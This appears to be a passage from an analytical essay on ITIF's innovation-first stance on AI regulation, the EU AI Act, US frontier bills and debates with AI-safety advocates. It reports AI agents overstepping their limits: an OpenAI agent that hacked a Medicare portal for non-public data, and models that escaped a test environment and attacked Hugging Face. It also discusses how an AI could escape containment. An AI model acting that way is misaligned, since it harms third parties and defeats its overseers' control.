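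The detailed positions on agencies and licences therefore come from Castro, McLaughlin, Omaar and, more recently, Michelle Lopes Maldonado, who works on AI policy at the Center for Data Innovation. Atkinson led ITIF when it published the earlier positions and presumably found them acceptable. Maldonado's statements came after he gave up the presidency in May 2026.

### Risk tiers and the EU AI Act

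The EU AI Act is the most prominent example of risk-based regulation. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, requires disclosure for others such as chatbots, and leaves most other uses unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. ITIF's analysts have criticised the Act for years, mostly for how it classifies AI systems and the requirements it sets for them. They seldom object to stricter rules for greater dangers.

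Castro (2023) gives the fullest account of ITIF's view in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*. One of his principles is to regulate sectors, not technologies. He compares AI to a knife, which regulators treat differently in a hospital, a kitchen and a factory. He writes that a single set of rules for every sector would demand too much of some and too little of others. Another of his principles is to regulate performance instead of process. For example, a regulator should make lenders show that their credit models assess risk accurately for every group that discrimination law protects, rather than tell them to train the models on diverse data.

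Both principles are compatible with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. Castro calls safety concerns about self-driving cars and medical devices reasonable, and he would let the regulators of those industries deal with them. He rejects a single law that grades AI across the whole economy. His position is closer to the Act than it sounds, because the Act's high-risk list consists largely of uses, as his knife comparison would suggest. But the Act gives all those uses much the same duties, many of which concern process.

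Castro's other complaints are about details. The first draft defined AI so broadly that it would probably have covered Microsoft Excel. In its impact assessment, the Commission considered a hypothetical recruitment program that the law might keep off the market, and concluded that the right to non-discrimination "prevails over the loss of economic activity". Castro replied that such a program might reduce discrimination by judging candidates more objectively than people do. He is right that the Commission should have considered this. But finding out whether a given program does so would take a test, and a rule requiring such a test would satisfy his own principle of regulating performance.

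The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and gives it extra scrutiny, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for either number. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although lawmakers meant to capture only a few. Developers can also build a small model that inherits much of a large one's ability, and it may fall outside the rules altogether.

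Maldonado proposes a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which CAISI would update regularly. She credits the EU's law for letting a developer rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and for letting the Commission change the threshold as technology improves. She also accepts that a relatively small number of models "warrant exceptional regulation". This is a change from 2019, when Castro and McLaughlin wrote that governments should regulate the application of AI and not the tool.

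The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its most demanding part. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the listed high-risk uses gained 16 months. The timetable is now:

| Date | Rules that take effect |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
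| December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover |

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the amendments simplify compliance, keep the risk-based approach and ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the high-risk duties are still too demanding and the EU has only postponed them. ITIF's complaint about the content of those duties thus has some support among European lawyers, and the postponement does not address it.

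### Does regulation slow innovation?

Nobody can yet measure how the Act's high-risk rules affect innovation, because they don't apply until December 2027. The best evidence comes from other laws, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law. Castro and McLaughlin wrote that the GDPR had reduced investment in European technology start-ups and cut the market share of small online advertising firms by 30 per cent.

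Later research also found large effects. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps. But the GDPR affected nearly the whole store at once, so it is hard to find a comparison group and rule out other causes. The estimate also excludes any gains in privacy.

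Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen made a cleaner comparison in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021). Many French labour rules apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, so the economists could compare firms just below that size with the rest. The share of firms that innovate dropped sharply just below the threshold, as one would expect if owners avoided growing past it. The economists estimated that the rules lowered innovation across the economy by about 5.4 per cent. The rules reduced incremental improvements but not radical inventions.

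This study supports another of Castro's ten principles, that rules should treat firms equally whatever their size, because exemptions for small firms can discourage them from growing. It offers less support for the fear that regulation will hold back breakthroughs. The study concerns labour law and small firms, whereas California's strictest frontier rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Few companies are close enough to that threshold to limit their growth to avoid the rules.

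Some supporters of the Act think that good regulation helps innovation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, supports this view by citing the Act's regulatory sandboxes, provisions for real-world tests and help for small businesses. The usual reasoning is that rules create trust and trust creates demand. Castro complained that a Commission spokesperson had asserted this with "virtually no evidence", and the position paper argues for it without measuring the effect.

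A Brookings Institution review from April 2026 found that the European evidence was mixed, but that uncertainty about rules was more consistently harmful. Given that finding, it is doubtful that postponing the AI Act helped business. Companies gained time, but those that had prepared for August 2026 learned that the dates can move, and they can't be sure that the duties won't change before the new dates.

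### The American bills of late 2026

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI before it, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much the government itself controls the testing and release of models.

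| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government may block a dangerous model | Government approval for each advanced model | Government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block a model |

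Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties, and CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

Castro's most recent guidance is more general. In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 16 November 2026), he warns against a coalition of left-wing and right-wing populists whose agenda could include pauses in AI development and "expansive regulations" on everything from model safety to competition. He prefers a coalition of pragmatists that would combine "sensible safeguards" with faster adoption, more federal money for AI safety research and support for a federal standards centre for superintelligence. Readers therefore have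 to infer what the innovation principle implies for each bill from ITIF's general procedure and its earlier statements.

The revised FRONTIER Act comes closest to what ITIF has accepted. Maldonado (2026), in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, welcomed a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte for its transparency rules, licensed independent auditors and single federal standard. The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision lets stronger state laws stand, so ITIF would probably like the audits but object to the patchwork.

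The MONITOR Act is the clearest conflict with the 2019 report, in which Castro and McLaughlin mocked rules that require official permission as "Mother may I?" regulation. They could support the Act only by treating frontier models as an exception, as they treated nuclear power. Maldonado's endorsement of "exceptional regulation" for these models partly supports such an exception, but she meant special rules rather than a licence.

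The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify. Its limits on the growth of capabilities resemble the development pauses that Castro opposes, but its liability rule is close to the innovation principle because it lets companies proceed and makes them pay for the harm they cause. The liability rule also fills a gap in existing law. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) of models that "break out of test environments" and hack other companies' systems. Laws against hacking generally punish people who meant to break in, and in these cases nobody may have meant to. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so only preventive rules can protect people from harm on that scale.

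ITIF's preferred default may no longer be available. In March, Castro praised the Trump administration in *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (2026) for a plan that did not regulate "from a place of fear". By August, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, described the administration's control over new frontier models as "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", run in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Hashim and colleagues likewise think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise current practice. If they are right, Congress would be choosing between a licence with published rules and one that depends on the White House's discretion. Someone who cares about innovation has reason to prefer the published rules, because companies can at least plan around them.

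## How did AI-safety advocates answer Atkinson, and whose predictions held up?

Atkinson argued with AI-safety researchers in person before he wrote his main case against precaution. On 30 June 2015, he joined four researchers on an ITIF panel in Washington about whether superintelligent computers threatened humanity. Two of them were openly worried: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on keeping very capable AI under human control.

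Neither Soares nor Russell wanted to stop AI research, and Soares said so explicitly, according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* He objected that the field spent billions of dollars a year on making machines more capable and very little on making them follow human goals. InsideSources reported that he told Atkinson even a five per cent chance of human extinction would be a huge problem. Russell compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, where the damage becomes irreversible past a certain point. He wanted researchers to think about such dangers while they could still change course.

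Atkinson agreed with more of this than his later rhetoric suggests. According to McQuinn's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (ITIF, 2015), he accepted that work on safety precautions should already be under way but objected to how the researchers talked. He warned that "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or create a backlash that halted progress. He wanted to double or triple AI research, and he accused some of the panel of Luddism. But researchers can hardly raise money to study a danger without describing it.

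### The Luddite Award and the reply to it

That December ITIF announced the candidates for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for the year's worst opponents of innovation. The name refers to the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. The ten nominees included "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse and campaigners for a ban on "killer robots" (ITIF, 2015). The alarmists won in January 2016 with 27 per cent of a public vote. In announcing the result, ITIF argued that panic could discourage public and private investment in AI.

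Russell had already replied with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute. The institute published their reply on 24 December 2015. They called the charge of Luddism bizarre, since thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters supporting work on AI safety. ITIF had singled out Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and Musk had landed a rocket days before the reply. They added that ITIF's standard would also make Alan Turing a Luddite, because he too had seen that superhuman machines could be a problem.

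ITIF had also argued that trying to stop an arms race in autonomous weapons would harm AI research and national security. Russell and Tegmark replied that the bans on biological and chemical weapons had harmed neither the sciences nor American security. President Nixon had said that giving up biological weapons would not weaken the United States. The comparison works well for the sciences but is weaker on security, because the Soviet Union signed the biological convention and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme.

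Their most important argument was about timing. ITIF had written that superintelligence was "a long, long way off" and that nobody should dispute this. Russell and Tegmark replied that scientists did dispute it, with estimates ranging from never to not very far off. They added that early research made sense even if superintelligence was decades away, because the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer. They denied wanting to slow AI down and argued that neglecting safety was more likely to do so, because a visible failure of control could damage public confidence.

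Atkinson conceded part of this when he announced the winners. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," he said of Musk and Stephen Hawking, but he maintained that they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse by demonising AI. He does not seem to have answered the arguments about weapons and early research directly, though he later called the fear of extinction a myth in his 2016 report.

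Gizmodo Australia also criticised the award, saying ITIF had "gone too far". In February 2016 ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* criticised Atkinson by name and asked whether supporters of the treaties on nuclear proliferation and ozone-destroying chemicals were Luddites too. It shared some of ITIF's impatience with exaggerated fears but recommended pointing out the errors instead of insulting the people who made them.

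### Did alarm starve AI of money?

AI funding has grown sharply since 2015. That year, Russell and Tegmark cited the $1 billion committed to the newly founded OpenAI as arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history. In a 2026 essay for The Ripon Forum, Atkinson cites a McKinsey estimate that American spending on AI was $592 billion in 2025 alone. A commitment to one organisation and a country's annual spending aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences in definition.

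Warnings from inside a company have not scared investors away either. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that he thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Anthropic was then weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The sale took place in November, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

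Investment might have been even higher without the warnings, but the warnings may also have attracted some of it. Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he worried about unsafe AI, and the success of its ChatGPT set off much of the spending. This is a problem for Atkinson's theory, and perhaps a bigger one for Russell and Tegmark, who had counted the OpenAI money as an investment in "beneficial AI research".

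Atkinson's fear of a political backlash has held up better. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. The bill has not become law, and AI progress has not halted. It is also unclear how much of the backlash comes from talk of doomsday and how much from what AI systems have done.

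### How far off was superintelligence?

The 2015 panellists estimated that superhuman intelligence was anywhere from 5 to 150 years away. The shortest estimate was wrong, since 2020 passed without it. One of the most sceptical forecasts has also fared badly. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that anyone would integrate abilities such as language and planning in one machine, but by 2026 ordinary commercial models did both.

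Recent progress has been very fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for one of its models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

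Mathematics changed even faster. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the release in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), on the forum LessWrong, a writer called djbinder reported that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been solved from 1992 to 2025.

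None of this is superintelligence yet. The best agent still falls short of professionals on most freelance projects, and household robots remain limited. A defender of Atkinson could point out that eleven years have passed without superintelligence, but his certainty has not held up. ITIF wrote in 2015 that the distance to superintelligence "should not be debatable", and Atkinson's asteroid comparison in 2018 was at least as confident. Russell and Tegmark claimed only that the date was uncertain. They were right, although their range included "never", so few outcomes could have proved them wrong.

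Atkinson's 2019 forecasts were mostly about how slowly firms adopt new technology, and the evidence on adoption is more favorable to him. The Remote Labor Index measures what agents can do and provides little evidence of how many employers use them. In a February 2026 Ripon Forum essay, he cited an MIT study which found that most companies using AI were not getting the results they wanted. He took this as a sign that AI was entering the "trough of disillusionment", the phase in which a technology disappoints people who expected too much. That may have been a fair description of business customers, but it was a poorly timed guide to what the models were about to do.

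He remains equally calm about jobs. According to ITIF's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), he said in November 2025 that losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal only about six weeks of normal labour-market turnover. But normal turnover includes people who leave for a better job, so it is a poor measure of what happens to someone whose occupation is disappearing.

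### The Medicare breach

Atkinson's case depends mainly on the premise that governments can correct AI's harms as they appear, which a 2026 incident in Australia tests. OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

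| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
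| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the incident |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The limited damage fits Atkinson's view, because the agency could fix the flaw and nobody seems to have suffered a loss that money or an apology couldn't make up for.

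The delay fits it much less well. Services Australia learned of the breach 83 days after it happened, from the company whose agent was responsible. If the harm had been growing, the agency would have lost almost three months in which to stop it. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* recounts another case, in which a group of OpenAI models escaped from a test in July and attacked the technology company Hugging Face. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the attack and alerted the FBI.

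ITIF could reasonably answer that companies should have to report incidents promptly. Castro (2025), in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, had already recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems, and a duty to report does not hold back any technology. Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for reporting late. But a company can't report a breach until it notices it, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach in its own records. The planned Australian standards therefore also require security controls while a model is in development, before it has harmed anyone.

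The incident also raises doubts about existing law, which ITIF wants regulators to consider before they write new rules. The Associated Press noted in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) that it is not clear the breach broke any Australian law. A government review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct. Russell and Tegmark predicted in 2015 that local failures of control could turn the public against AI. So far they are half right, because the failures have produced plans for regulation but have not slowed research.

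### What safety advocates ask for now

The advocates' demands have changed more than Atkinson's answer. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the denial of any wish to slow AI, asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Soares went further in 2025, when he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes as a proposal to "effectively outlaw" AI progress. KPBS (2025) reported Soares's view that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

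Atkinson could take this as proof that talk of doom leads to demands to stop. Soares could reply that he had asked for safety research while there was still time, and that companies spent the next decade racing to advance AI. Both accounts fit the facts, but the second better explains why people who had once been relaxed about the risks also changed their minds. Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, long expected AI to advance gradually and people to make it safe, but in September 2026 he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

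If Christiano is right about irreversibility, harms can't be corrected afterward, which makes a strong case for binding rules. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (January 2026) goes further and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, arguing that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Gabe and Shimi's *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (2026) argues more broadly that harmful uses of a new technology are easier to find than good ones, so each invention brings a dangerous period before laws and customs catch up. It also argues that society no longer absorbs these shocks reliably. This contradicts Atkinson's reading of history, but how reliably a society absorbs shocks is hard to measure, and people have made similar claims about most centuries.

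*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a milder proposal, which is to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building up the government's ability to act later. Winter and Bullock think some measures can reduce risk while hardly hindering innovation. LawAI, the institute where they work, argues for starting now because this capacity takes years to build. Atkinson could accept most of this without giving up the innovation principle. Applying that principle requires such capacity, since a government that intends to repair harms as they appear must have people who can recognise them.

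The replies that name Atkinson or ITIF date from the months around the Luddite Award. The newer arguments are directed at other people. Gabe and Shimi, for instance, answer technological optimists in general and cite a venture capital firm's manifesto.

### How ITIF answers them

Castro, by contrast, replied by name to Hubinger and Jacob Coxon in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, 16 September 2026). Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month and had warned that the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

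Castro first objects that Hubinger's 10 per cent has no empirical basis, because no AI has ever tried to exterminate humanity and so there is no record to calculate a frequency from. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) agrees that nobody can determine the odds scientifically. The published guesses also describe different events. Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is for extinction, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25 per cent is for things going "really, really badly". But a lack of evidence for 10 per cent is not evidence that the probability is near zero, and Castro needs it to be very low if everyone could die.

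He tries to show that the probability is low by listing what would have to happen. An AI would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and then overcome the remaining physical and institutional obstacles. Long chains of events tend to be improbable, but how improbable depends on how likely each step is. If each of the five steps has a 63 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 10 per cent chance, which is Hubinger's figure. At 21 per cent each, the chance drops to about one in 2,500, the point at which the two-year delay in the earlier example stopped being worthwhile. Earlier steps can also make later ones more likely, since a vastly more capable system would find it easier to gain resources and avoid detection.

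Castro writes that researchers have demonstrated pieces of this chain in controlled settings. When he wrote this, OpenAI's models had already left one such setting and attacked Hugging Face. That falls far short of extinction, but it makes a failure of containment, one step in the chain, seem less remote than he suggests.

Atkinson compares fears about superintelligence to physicists' worry that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. But the physicists could check their worry against evidence, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. There is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence.

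Castro is more convincing when he argues that capable AI can help make AI safe, by finding vulnerabilities or testing safeguards. A pause would deprive researchers of some of those tools. He wants governments and companies to test dangerous capabilities, improve containment and study alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) also recommends that Congress strengthen safety research, while arguing that a ban would give China a decisive lead. Russell and Soares asked for something similar at an ITIF event in 2015. The remaining disagreement is over whether AI developers should have to wait for the results of that research.

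Atkinson has stayed out of that dispute. In his Ripon Forum essay, he urges policymakers to "do no harm" and not to give in to "the Luddites" who want to tax and regulate AI. He lists fourteen complaints about AI that he considers incorrect, from racial bias to higher electricity bills, but extinction and loss of control are not among them. He came closer to the subject on 8 October 2026 with *Techno-Doom Panics Are Wired Into Our Brains*. According to the summary on ITIF's *Publications* page, he argues that people react to uncertainty with fear before they reason about it. This is less likely to explain the concerns of Russell or Christiano, who have been thinking about the problem for at least a decade, than those of someone who has just read a frightening headline.
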